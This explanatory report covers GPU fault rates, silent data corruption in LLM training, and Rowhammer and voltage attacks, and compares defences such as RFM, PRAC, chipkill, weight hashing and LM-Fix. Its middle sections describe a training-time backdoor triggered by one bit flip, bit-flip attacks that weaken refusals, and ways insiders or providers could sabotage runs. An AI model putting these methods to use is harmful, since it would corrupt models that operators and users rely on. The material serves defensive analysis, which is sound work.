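Most evidence on failures covers errors that the hardware reports. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) counted serious GPU errors in the logs of Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois. Its 448 A100 GPUs had 14,821 errors in 895 days, or one every 1.4 hours. Its 608 H100 GPUs had 1,821 in 146 days, or one every 1.9 hours.

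The two generations had different weak points. On the A100s, a small control processor caused 3,857 of the errors, and nearly all of these recurred or left the GPU unusable. After one such error, a server was out of service for 23 hours. The H100s had only three errors of this kind, but their memory was less reliable. Each H100 averaged 88,768 hours between uncorrectable memory errors, and each A100 averaged 283,271. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory, which is 96 GB compared with the A100's 40 GB.

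At Delta's rate of one error per H100 every 88,768 hours, or about ten years, a training run on 16,000 H100s would have an error about every five and a half hours. Delta's H100s were still new, so an established cluster may have fewer. The H100s repaired or contained 92% of these errors, but containing an error means ending the program that hit it. In a training run, the other workers then have to wait or restart, because they need that program's gradient.

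The logs can't include silent errors, and figures for those are scarce. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, whose largest version used about 16,000 H100s. That is one every nine days, similar to Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures come from reports published by 2024, and Meta's includes only the cases that somebody noticed.

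### What real faulty servers did to a model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they sometimes made calculation errors without reporting them. They paired each with a healthy server and ran the same training on both. The software fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy servers produced identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware.

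Ma and colleagues first compared the results of individual parts of each layer, replacing the faulty server's numbers with the correct ones after each comparison so that errors couldn't build up. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values from the forward pass of the attention part were wrong. On 11 of the 15 servers, fewer than one value in 100,000 was wrong. Three of those 11 made no errors in this test, but did when they were checked less often. The researchers think frequent checking left the processors less busy, which made faults rarer.

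Some individual values were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the gradient as a whole changed little. In the worst case, the error was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

The researchers then let the errors build up while they trained a model similar in design to Llama 3 8B. The loss stayed almost identical on the faulty and healthy servers, but the weights drifted apart. One faulty server matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps and then drifted quickly. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most servers, even though some made millions of times as many errors as others. A small error seems to be enough to start the drift, and further errors add little to it.

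Different weights aren't necessarily worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on several sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension, the model from the healthy server scored 90.8%. Changing only the order of the training examples produced a model that answered 6.7% of the questions differently. Most of the models from faulty servers differed from the healthy server's model by no more than that.

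One server did far more damage. Its loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and the finished model scored zero, although Mistral-7B had scored 56.3% before fine-tuning. The loss also jumped on other servers, but early enough for training to recover. The server that ruined the CosmosQA model produced a good one when fine-tuning on another set of questions. The outcome depends on the task and on when the error occurs, so a successful run doesn't show that the hardware is sound.

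These results probably overstate what one bad server would do to a large run, because each model trained entirely on faulty hardware, with no healthy workers to dilute the errors. But the pre-training tests were short and produced no sudden jumps in the loss, which do occur in real pre-training. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer runs or larger models might show these jumps.

Two studies that deliberately injected faults found more visible damage. In one of them, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) tested LLaMA models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They saw brief jumps in the loss and the gradient, lasting changes in the weights, and NaN ("not a number") values. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single one can spread through the whole model.

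The location of a fault also matters, at least in the forward pass. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found lasting effects from faults in the calculations that determine how much each token influences the others. In the backward pass, the location mattered much less than the exponents of the gradients. The models it tested had about 1 billion parameters or fewer, so it is uncertain how far these patterns hold for the largest models.

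### Why arithmetic faults are harder to catch

ECC misses errors in an arithmetic unit because the unit produces a new number, which has no earlier check bits to compare it with. A defective unit may fail only occasionally, so the GPU can look healthy to the operator. Reloading the model doesn't repair the unit.

During inference, a weight corrupted by a memory fault keeps its wrong value until the model is reloaded, but during training the optimizer keeps updating it. The next update is added to the wrong value, and later ones may gradually reduce the error or build on it. If every worker has its own copy of the weights, only one copy is wrong at first, and it can stay different from the others because all the workers apply the same update. Many large runs instead save memory by dividing the weights among the workers, which send each other the parts they need, so all of them receive the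 wrong weight.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* is the most detailed study of faults during GPU calculations, but it covers inference, in which a trained model produces answers, rather than training. The researchers used software to flip bits in the registers of an A100 while it ran six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. On average, one flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%.

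Whether a fault causes a crash or a silent error depends largely on what the GPU is calculating. The GPU uses integer arithmetic to calculate memory addresses, and a wrong address often lies outside the program's memory, in which case the GPU stops the program. The researchers traced the causes of 200 silent errors. In 89% of them, the GPU had calculated with a wrong number. In one case, a flip in the top exponent bit had turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. In the remaining 11% of errors, the GPU had used a wrong but valid address, so it read or wrote the wrong data.

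The instructions that do most of a language model's computation, such as matrix multiplication, were among the least sensitive. Instructions that often calculate addresses were much more sensitive but rarer. The percentages can't be applied to training, because the study didn't test a backward pass or an optimizer. Training probably follows the same pattern, with wrong addresses usually stopping the job and wrong numbers ending up in the gradient.

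### How one bad gradient takes over a step

The size of a gradient is called its norm. To calculate it, a program squares every number in the gradient, adds the squares and takes the square root. Suppose a run has 1,000 workers and a normal gradient has a norm of about 1. A fault gives one worker a gradient with a norm of 1,000,000. The workers then calculate

average gradient = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀) / 1,000

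The faulty gradient contributes 1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000 to the average. The other 999 together contribute less than 1, even if they all point in the same direction, so the average has a norm of about 1,000.

Most large runs use gradient clipping, which shrinks the average if its norm exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, the program divides everything by about 1,000:

| | Part from the faulty worker | Part from the other 999 | Norm of the result |
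|---|---|---|---|
| After averaging | 1,000 | Less than 1 | About 1,000 |
| After clipping to 1 | About 1 | Less than 0.001 | 1 |

Clipping keeps the step at a normal length, but the step's direction is within a tenth of a degree of the faulty gradient's, and the 999 healthy workers have almost no influence on it. If each worker clipped its own gradient before averaging, the faulty one could contribute at most 0.001 to the average.

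A much smaller fault can also matter, because gradients from different pieces of text partly cancel out. If the 999 healthy gradients pointed in random directions, their average would have a norm of about 0.03, and a faulty gradient with a norm of 32 would have as much influence as all of them together.

Very large errors are often easier to notice than smaller ones. Flipping the top exponent bit of a BF16 gradient value of 0.001 turns it into about 3 × 10³⁵. The square of that number is too large for the 32-bit format, so the calculated norm becomes infinite, which a program can easily detect. A fault that multiplies a gradient by a few hundred does not make the norm infinite, so the same check would miss it.

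Ma and colleagues measured far smaller errors on real servers. The largest was 5.1% of a worker's gradient. If one of 1,000 workers had that error, the average gradient would change by about 0.005% of that worker's gradient. This may help explain why large runs can tolerate a bad server for some time without anyone noticing.

### How the error outlasts the step

The optimizer remembers earlier gradients. Adam, a very common one, keeps two running averages for each weight. One is of the gradient, *m*, and the other is of its square, *v*. With the usual default settings, it updates them as follows:

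m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × gradient

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × gradient²

It then changes the weight in proportion to m / √v. Suppose *m* and *v* are both about 1 for some weight, and a fault makes its gradient 1,000 for one step. Then *m* rises to about 101 and *v* to about 1,001, but dividing by √v limits the weight's change to roughly three times its usual size.

The error remains in both averages, though. *m* falls by 10% per step, so it keeps pushing the weight in the wrong direction for dozens of steps. *v* falls by only 0.1% per step. Once *m* is back to normal, √v is still about 30 times too large, so the weight barely changes. The excess in *v* takes about 7,000 steps to shrink to the size of *v*'s normal value. Many language-model runs replace 0.999 with 0.95, which makes the excess larger at first but shortens the recovery to about 200 steps.

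Gradient clipping doesn't prevent this, because it limits the norm of the whole gradient and not individual values. In a model with 8 billion weights, a gradient with a norm of 1 has typical values of about 1/90,000. A fault can make a single value so large that it accounts for nearly the whole norm, and after clipping that value is still tens of thousands of times too large.

An error can last even longer in a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's averages from which a run can restart after a crash. Suppose the software saves one every 1,000 steps, a fault occurs at step 10,400, and the operator notices a problem at step 12,600. The checkpoints from steps 11,000 and 12,000 both contain the error, so the operator must return to step 10,000 and repeat 2,600 steps.

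This assumes that the operator knows when the fault occurred. Ma and colleagues warn that silent errors may affect a run for an unknown time before they show up in the loss. A checksum on the checkpoint doesn't help, since it only confirms that the software's values were saved correctly, even if those values were already wrong.

### A model trained to break with one flip

In one attack on training, the training hardware works correctly and the fault comes later. Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, assume an attacker who controls how a model is trained and can later flip a bit on the device that runs it. The attacker prepares two versions of an image classifier that differ by only about one bit. The victim receives the version that works normally. Flipping the bit turns it into the other version, which misclassifies one particular image, such as a photograph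 of a certain stop sign, in the way the attacker wants.

The researchers repeated this for 1,000 images in each of eight tests, with 4-bit and 8-bit models. The attack needed between 1.02 and 1.18 flips on average. Without the manipulated training, the same method needed 48 flips for an 8-bit ResNet-18 and 68 for an 8-bit VGG-19, another image classifier.

Inspecting the model before use is unlikely to reveal the attack because the delivered version doesn't yet misbehave. A backdoor detector flagged none of the 800 prepared models the researchers tested. Fine-tuning the delivered model helped more, and the planned flip then worked in only 21% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. But an attacker who could search the fine-tuned model again usually succeeded with a few more flips.

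The attack requires a lot of access. Dong and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be an employee who trains the model, or an outsider who publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face. Either would still need a way to flip one specific bit in the victim's memory. Dong and colleagues counted the flips needed but did not test whether they could be made in real memory. They also tested only image classifiers, mostly with one target image at a time. With four target images, the attack needed about six flips, and the altered model's general accuracy fell to 76%.

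An attacker who controls training can also add an ordinary backdoor, which needs no hardware fault, so the later flip is useful mainly if the victim checks models carefully before using them.

### Lightning and faults during computation

Lightning, the voltage and frequency attack by Qiu and colleagues, needs control of the GPU driver. A dishonest cloud provider or someone who has taken over the hypervisor would have this control, but an ordinary customer wouldn't. In the most precise test, which used a small network for recognising handwritten digits, 67.9% of attempts produced the wrong digit the attacker had chosen. Qiu and colleagues did not attack training, explaining that inference is easier and faster to test.

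In their experiments, faults at random moments did little harm to image classifiers. Random faults in one of many training workers would probably do even less, unless a fault produced an enormous gradient. Steering a language model towards a chosen behaviour would be far harder, because the attacker would have to push the weights in a consistent direction over many steps while the model, the text and the gradients kept changing. Faults that last too long also crash the GPU, which draws the operator's attention.

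Timing matters less for sabotage, because a run lasts for weeks and gives the attacker many chances to cause one very bad gradient. The operator may blame the error on a worn-out part. A provider that controls the power settings could plausibly do this, but Lightning didn't test it, and the consumer cards it used differ from the data-centre GPUs in large runs.

### Who could get close enough?

The possible attackers differ mainly in whether they need a hardware fault at all:

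| Route | What the attacker can already do | What a hardware fault would add |
|---|---|---|
| Insider on the training team | Change code, data, weights or checkpoints | A cover story |
| Hijacked training job | Change gradients and weights in software | Very little |
| Dishonest provider or administrator | Control the machine and its power settings | A way around protection that hides the customer's memory |
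| Stranger on a rented, shared GPU | Run a separate program on the same card | A way into the training job |

An insider can corrupt a training run most easily by changing a few training examples or editing a checkpoint, which requires no special equipment and gives much better control over the result than a fault. The main advantage of a fault is that it can look like an accident. But an insider can get the same cover by corrupting a gradient in software, since the other workers in the run can't determine what caused the wrong values.

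Hijacking a training job gives an attacker similar control. An attacker who steals a researcher's password or adds malicious code to a library that the training program uses can run code with the program's permissions, and that code can directly multiply a gradient by a million. There appears to be no public record of anyone hijacking a large training run to corrupt the model, although companies may have kept such cases private or never discovered them.

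A stranger who rents time on the same GPU would need a hardware fault to corrupt a training run, because the software keeps the two programs apart. In their GPUThor study, Lin and colleagues assume that cloud customers take turns on a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Someone fine-tuning a model on such a card could be exposed. With only one worker, a bad gradient also isn't diluted by averaging it with gradients from other workers.

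Large training runs rarely offer this opportunity. There seem to be no public figures on how often training clusters are shared, but the way the work is divided makes sharing unlikely. Ma and colleagues explain that large runs commonly split each layer across all the processors in a server. Such a job leaves no GPU in the server free for another customer. Large runs also normally use GPUs with HBM, on which no one has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack.

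University clusters are more open. During the study by Cui and colleagues, users submitted about 1.4 million jobs to Delta's GPU servers, each of which has at least four GPUs. Because 74% of these jobs ran on a single GPU, jobs from different users may run side by side on one server. Only 2% used five or more GPUs, so most were far smaller than a training run for a large language model.

An outside attacker could also try to stop a run instead of corrupting it. Any detected error that forces a GPU reset interrupts the job, and in a large run one failed GPU can hold up thousands of others. The attacker would still need to execute code on one of the GPUs used for training, and the operator would lose only the work since the last checkpoint.

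## Which protections cover which components?

No single protection covers all the hardware that a language model uses, and the arithmetic units have almost no protection. The most precise defence against Rowhammer counts how often each memory row opens, but so far it exists mainly in standards and research papers. Software checks on the weights add little overhead and work on most hardware, but they usually detect a wrong weight only after the model has used it.

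### Refresh management

With TRR, a memory chip refreshes threatened rows during its regular refreshes and gets no extra time when a program opens rows unusually fast. Refresh management (RFM) provides that time. The memory controller counts row openings in each bank, and the chip selects which rows to refresh.

*Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, which sets two limits on the count. Once the count reaches the lower limit, the controller can send an RFM command, which gives the chip time to refresh the neighbours of busy rows and reduces the count by a fixed amount. The controller may postpone the command to save time, but once the count reaches the upper limit, the bank accepts no more requests until a refresh lowers the count.

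The count covers a whole bank, so it can't be used to tell which row is under attack. Semiconductor Engineering's *DRAM's Whac‑A‑Mole Security Crisis* calls the method imprecise for this reason. The chip still has to pick the right rows to refresh, and its tracker may be as limited as those used for TRR.

RFM is part of the DDR5, LPDDR5, GDDR6 and HBM3 standards, but computers don't always use it. *McSee* (Jattke, Marazzi et al., 2025) used an oscilloscope to record the signals between processors and memory. None of the tested Intel and AMD processors sent any RFM commands, although a third of the tested DDR5 modules needed them for proper protection. The Intel processors instead opened some extra rows, which refreshes those rows.

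GPUs are more likely to use RFM. Nazaraliyev and colleagues detected it on GeForce RTX cards and on a Jetson AGX Orin. GPUThor, by Lin and colleagues, suggests that RFM may help explain why some of the tested cards had no bit flips. No published test appears to compare the same card with and without RFM.

RFM also creates a new weakness, because a program can trigger the pauses deliberately. Nazaraliyev and colleagues slowed other programs on the same GPU by a factor of 4.8 on average. They also measured the pauses to identify which application another user was running.

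### Counting every row

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) gives each row its own counter, stored in extra memory cells. When a count gets too high, the chip signals the memory controller, which stops serving requests and sends RFM commands so that the chip can refresh the neighbouring rows (*Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions*, 2024).

An attacker can't overload this system by opening many different rows, because every row has its own counter. The most sensitive cells in the GPUThor study flipped after about 12,300 openings, so a chip that acted after 1,000 would refresh them long before they flipped. *QPRAC* (Woo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design meant to stay secure even if future cells flip after far fewer openings.

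JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, added PRAC to DDR5 in 2024, according to the announcement published by TechPowerUp. PRAC is optional. According to *Loaded Dice* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), its counters take up space on the chip, and updating one every time a row opens slows the memory.

An exact count doesn't guarantee a secure design either. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) shows that the pauses can leak information about other programs, much as they do with RFM, and proposes a fix that reduces performance by 3.4%. In *AutoPRAC* (2026), Qu and Saileshwar search for attacks on PRAC using model checkers, programs that systematically explore the states a design can reach.

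There appears to be no public evidence that any server or GPU now on sale uses PRAC. The news site 3DTested reports that LPDDR6, the next standard for low-power memory, includes PRAC. Owners of vulnerable DDR5 modules can instead refresh them three times as often, but this slowed a standard set of processor benchmarks by 8.4%.

### Codes that survive more than one wrong bit

A SECDED code can correct only one wrong bit in a block. A chipkill code treats all the bits that one memory chip contributes as a single unit and can correct that unit however many of its bits are wrong.

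Suppose four chips hold the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 6, and two more chips hold check values. The first check value is the sum, 16. The second multiplies each number by its chip's position before adding:

1 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 43

If the third chip returns 9 instead of 2, the sum is 7 too high and the second total is 21 too high. Dividing 21 by 7 gives 3, so the third chip is wrong and its number should be 7 lower. Real codes use different arithmetic but the same principle.

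The method can fail if two chips return wrong numbers. If the first and third chips each return a number that is 2 too high, the totals are off by 4 and 8. Since 8 / 4 = 2, the hardware identifies the second chip as faulty and changes its number, which was correct. Rowhammer can cause this kind of error, because opening a row in a memory module opens it in several chips at once.

Many servers support chipkill. A common DDR4 layout for it has 16 chips for data and 2 for check bits, so it needs no more check bits than SECDED. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* says servers have ECC on by default, but a cloud customer usually can't tell which kind.

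GPUs are harder to protect this way because each GDDR6 chip has its own connection to the GPU, so a block of data normally comes from one chip. If a code were spread over several chips, the GPU would have to read all of them for every block. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger codes for GPUs but expect them to use more memory and bandwidth. They report that even the A100 and later server GPUs rely on SECDED-level protection.

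### Keeping tenants apart

Single-tenant hosting removes the threat from co-tenants, but not from the customer's own untrusted programs or a dishonest provider. A customer whose model keeps a GPU busy 20% of the time also still pays for the idle 80%.

A cheaper option is to let customers share the machine but keep their data far enough apart that hammering by one can't affect another's rows. If hammering affects rows up to two places away, two unused rows between customers are enough. The amount of memory wasted depends on how finely the system divides it. Leaving two rows unused at the edge of a large block wastes almost nothing, but leaving one unused after every used row wastes half the memory.

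Lin and colleagues cite several such designs for CPU memory, including Siloz, which uses natural boundaries inside memory chips to separate virtual machines. They think these designs could work on GPUs if the driver supported them. The driver currently assigns memory in 2 MB blocks, and different programs' blocks can share a bank.

Stopping the page-table attacks on GPUs would also require the driver to keep page tables away from every row that a program can hammer. Unused rows also don't help against ColumnDisturb, a newly discovered effect that acts along the columns of a chip.

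IOMMU isolation protects host memory from devices. The GPU attacks showed that it does not protect the GPU's own memory or data that the driver wrongly trusts.

### Cryptographic checks on memory

Unlike ECC, a tag calculated with a secret key can detect any number of wrong bits in memory. With the 28-bit tags that Intel's TDX can use, corrupted data have about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check.

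Research designs reduce the overhead of integrity tags by storing them in space that memory already has. CSI:Rowhammer stores them in the space for ECC bits. PT-Guard protects only page tables and stores the tags in unused bits of their entries. It is especially relevant to GPUs because most of the serious attacks corrupt page tables. Lin and colleagues say integrity checks like these would prevent their attacks, but nobody has measured the overhead on a GPU.

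A tag mainly detects errors, so an attacker who can flip bits can still crash the program. It also doesn't detect old data replayed with its old tag. Nvidia's confidential computing uses tags only on the links, not in GPU memory.

### Checksums of the loaded weights

A program can hash the loaded weights and compare the result with the hash of a trusted copy. The hash is a checksum that almost certainly changes if any weight does. Many programs make this comparison when they load a model, but it misses later faults, such as those on the idle Neural Compute Stick.

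Repeating the check limits how long a wrong weight can stay in use. If the program checks once a minute, a flip at a random moment remains undetected for 30 seconds on average and 60 at most. In 60 seconds, a model running at 50 tokens per second could write 3,000 tokens. The check can also miss temporary damage. An attacker with write access who changed a weight for six seconds and then restored it would have about a 10% chance of being caught.

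The cost is small compared with that of ECC, which Lin and colleagues put at 6.25% of a GDDR6 card's memory and up to 10% of its speed. Suppose a 48 GB card holds 16 GB of weights, hashes them at 100 GB per second and does nothing else meanwhile. Each check then takes 16 / 100 = 0.16 seconds:

| Protection | Memory used | Time lost | How long a flipped weight can stay in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | 3 GB | Up to 10% | Corrected at the next read, if only one bit in the block is wrong |
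| Hash every 60 seconds | Almost none | 0.27% | Up to 60 seconds |
| Hash every 1.6 seconds | Almost none | 10% | Up to 1.6 seconds |

Hashing the weights once a minute therefore takes far less time than ECC does in the worst case. But ECC covers everything in GPU memory, while the hash covers only the weights, not the KV cache or Nvidia's library code. An attacker who controls the GPU could also change the hashing program. ECC and hashing work best together, since the hash can catch a wrong weight that ECC missed.

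The hash can only detect errors, so the operator still needs a clean copy of the model to fix them. Some accelerators, including the Neural Compute Stick 2, don't let software read the weights back, so this method doesn't work on them.

### Reloading and range limits

An operator can also reload the model at fixed times without checking it. At 4 GB per second, reading 16 GB from disk takes four seconds, or about 0.1% of an hour. Reloading replaces any wrong weights, but the operator never learns that they were there. The reload must bypass the page cache, which may contain the same wrong bit. The attacker can repeat the flip, although reloading may move the weights to different memory cells.

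Range limits act during the computation. The operator records the normal range of each layer's activations, and the program replaces any value outside that range with the nearest allowed value. If the limit is 500, a faulty value of 10³⁸ becomes 500. The program needs a separate test for NaN values, because comparing NaN with a limit always returns false.

These limits stop only very large errors. Language models naturally produce a few extreme activations, so the limits have to be wide, and a wrong value of 400 would pass. Guo and colleagues ruined models by changing weights to values within the normal range, and errors in integer weights are already limited in size. Gradient clipping has a similar weakness in training, since it limits the size of an error without correcting its direction.

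### LM-Fix

Another way to check a model is to give it the same test prompt repeatedly, as *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) does. The model generates one token, and the program compares the numbers in its final layer with those from an intact copy. Any difference counts as a fault. The test can run every few minutes, or after each user's prompt and before the user gets the answer.

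The researchers flipped random bits in software on an A100, with 500,000 single-bit trials for each of ten models. Longer test prompts detected more flips but took more time:

| Model | Flips found, 1-token test | Flips found, 200-token test | Time added, 200-token test | Flips found, 1,000-token test | Time added, 1,000-token test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 47.6% | 96.6% | 7.7% | 98.9% | 28.9% |
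| Phi 4 mini, INT8 | 34.8% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 18.9% | 93.6% | 4.0% | 98.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 24.3% | 91.1% | 1.0% | 97.7% | 3.5% |

Across all ten models, the 200-token test detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of flips, averaging about 95%. Testing after every prompt increased running time by 1.0% to 7.7% when answers had up to 200 tokens. The percentage increase would be smaller for longer answers.

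Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. Tahmasivand and colleagues also tried two published attacks that weaken a model's refusals, using 5 to 25 flips on one model. LM-Fix detected every version of both attacks. They did not test LM-Fix against an attacker who knew the test prompt and searched for harmful flips that LM-Fix would miss.

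After detecting a fault, LM-Fix tries to repair the model without reloading it. It first clears the cache and repeats the test, in case the wrong value was only in the cache. If the fault persists, it finds the damaged layer by comparing each layer's output with a stored output, then narrows the search to specific rows and columns of that layer's weights. It calculates the original weights by solving a set of linear equations. This works for up to 50 damaged weights per layer and needs extra data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. The paper reports that the repair is more than 100 times faster than a full reload but gives no time in seconds.

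LM-Fix might detect changed library code, which a hash of the weights can't, because wrong code would probably change the test result too. But it has several gaps:

- **Brief faults.** A calculation error that spoils a user's answer may be gone when the test runs.
- **The KV cache.** The test prompt has its own cache entries, so damage to another user's entries goes unnoticed.
- **Unused experts.** In a mixture-of-experts model, the test prompt may never activate the damaged expert.
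- **False alarms.** Serving software often adds numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, which slightly changes the result. An exact comparison could mistake this for a fault, and the researchers report no false-alarm rate.

### Watching the error counters

Monitoring ECC counters adds almost no overhead and can reveal an attack while the attacker is still looking for weak cells. With ECC off, GPUThor caused about 600 bit flips per hour of hammering on the A6000. With ECC on, most of these would appear as corrected errors. Huawei's accelerators averaged 35 accidental memory errors per month, although they use a different type of memory.

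At that rate, the counter would reach 3,000 in five hours. Lin and colleagues found it unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an operator who reads it once a week could miss the sudden increase. Silent errors leave no record of their own. An attacker who already knows which cells are weak may need only a couple of minutes, which might add too few corrected errors to stand out.

A high error total is also poor evidence of an attack. Dell's support guide *PowerEdge* treats 3,081 single-bit errors on an example GPU as an ordinary memory fault. The error rate is more informative, especially if it rises whenever a particular customer's program runs.

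Operators can also watch for retired memory. After containing an uncorrectable error, a server GPU immediately stops using the affected page and replaces the row at a later reset, according to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*. Facebook Research's *row_remap*, a health check for computing clusters, checks for pending or failed replacements. It is meant to find defective memory, but several replacements in a short time could also indicate hammering.

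### The protections compared

In the table below, "shown" means researchers tested the protection on that component, either in an attack or by flipping bits in software. "Expected" means the protection should work by design, at least against some faults, but there appears to be no such test. "Absent" means the protection doesn't cover the component, or there is no public sign of it in current products. "Bypassed" means an attack has got past a protection that stopped earlier attacks.

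| Protection | Host memory | GDDR6 | HBM | Edge memory | Links between chips | GPU arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC in memory, CRC on links | Shown, bypassed | Shown, bypassed | Expected | Absent on many devices | Expected, for random errors | Absent |
| RFM | Absent on tested CPUs | Expected, on some cards | Expected, from HBM3 | Expected, on some boards | Absent | Absent |
| PRAC | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
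| Chipkill | Expected, on some servers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Single-tenant hosting | Expected | Expected | Expected | Absent | Expected, against co-tenants | Absent |
| Separate memory areas for tenants | Expected | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| IOMMU | Shown, bypassed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Cryptographic tags | Expected, with some TDX settings | Absent | Absent | Absent | Expected, with confidential computing | Absent |
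| Repeated hash of the weights | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected, if software can read the weights | Expected, for errors during loading | Absent |
| Range limits on activations | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| LM-Fix | Expected | Expected | Shown, in software | Expected | Expected, for lasting damage | Expected, for recurring faults |
| ECC counters | Expected | Shown, with gaps | Expected | Absent on many devices | Absent | Absent |
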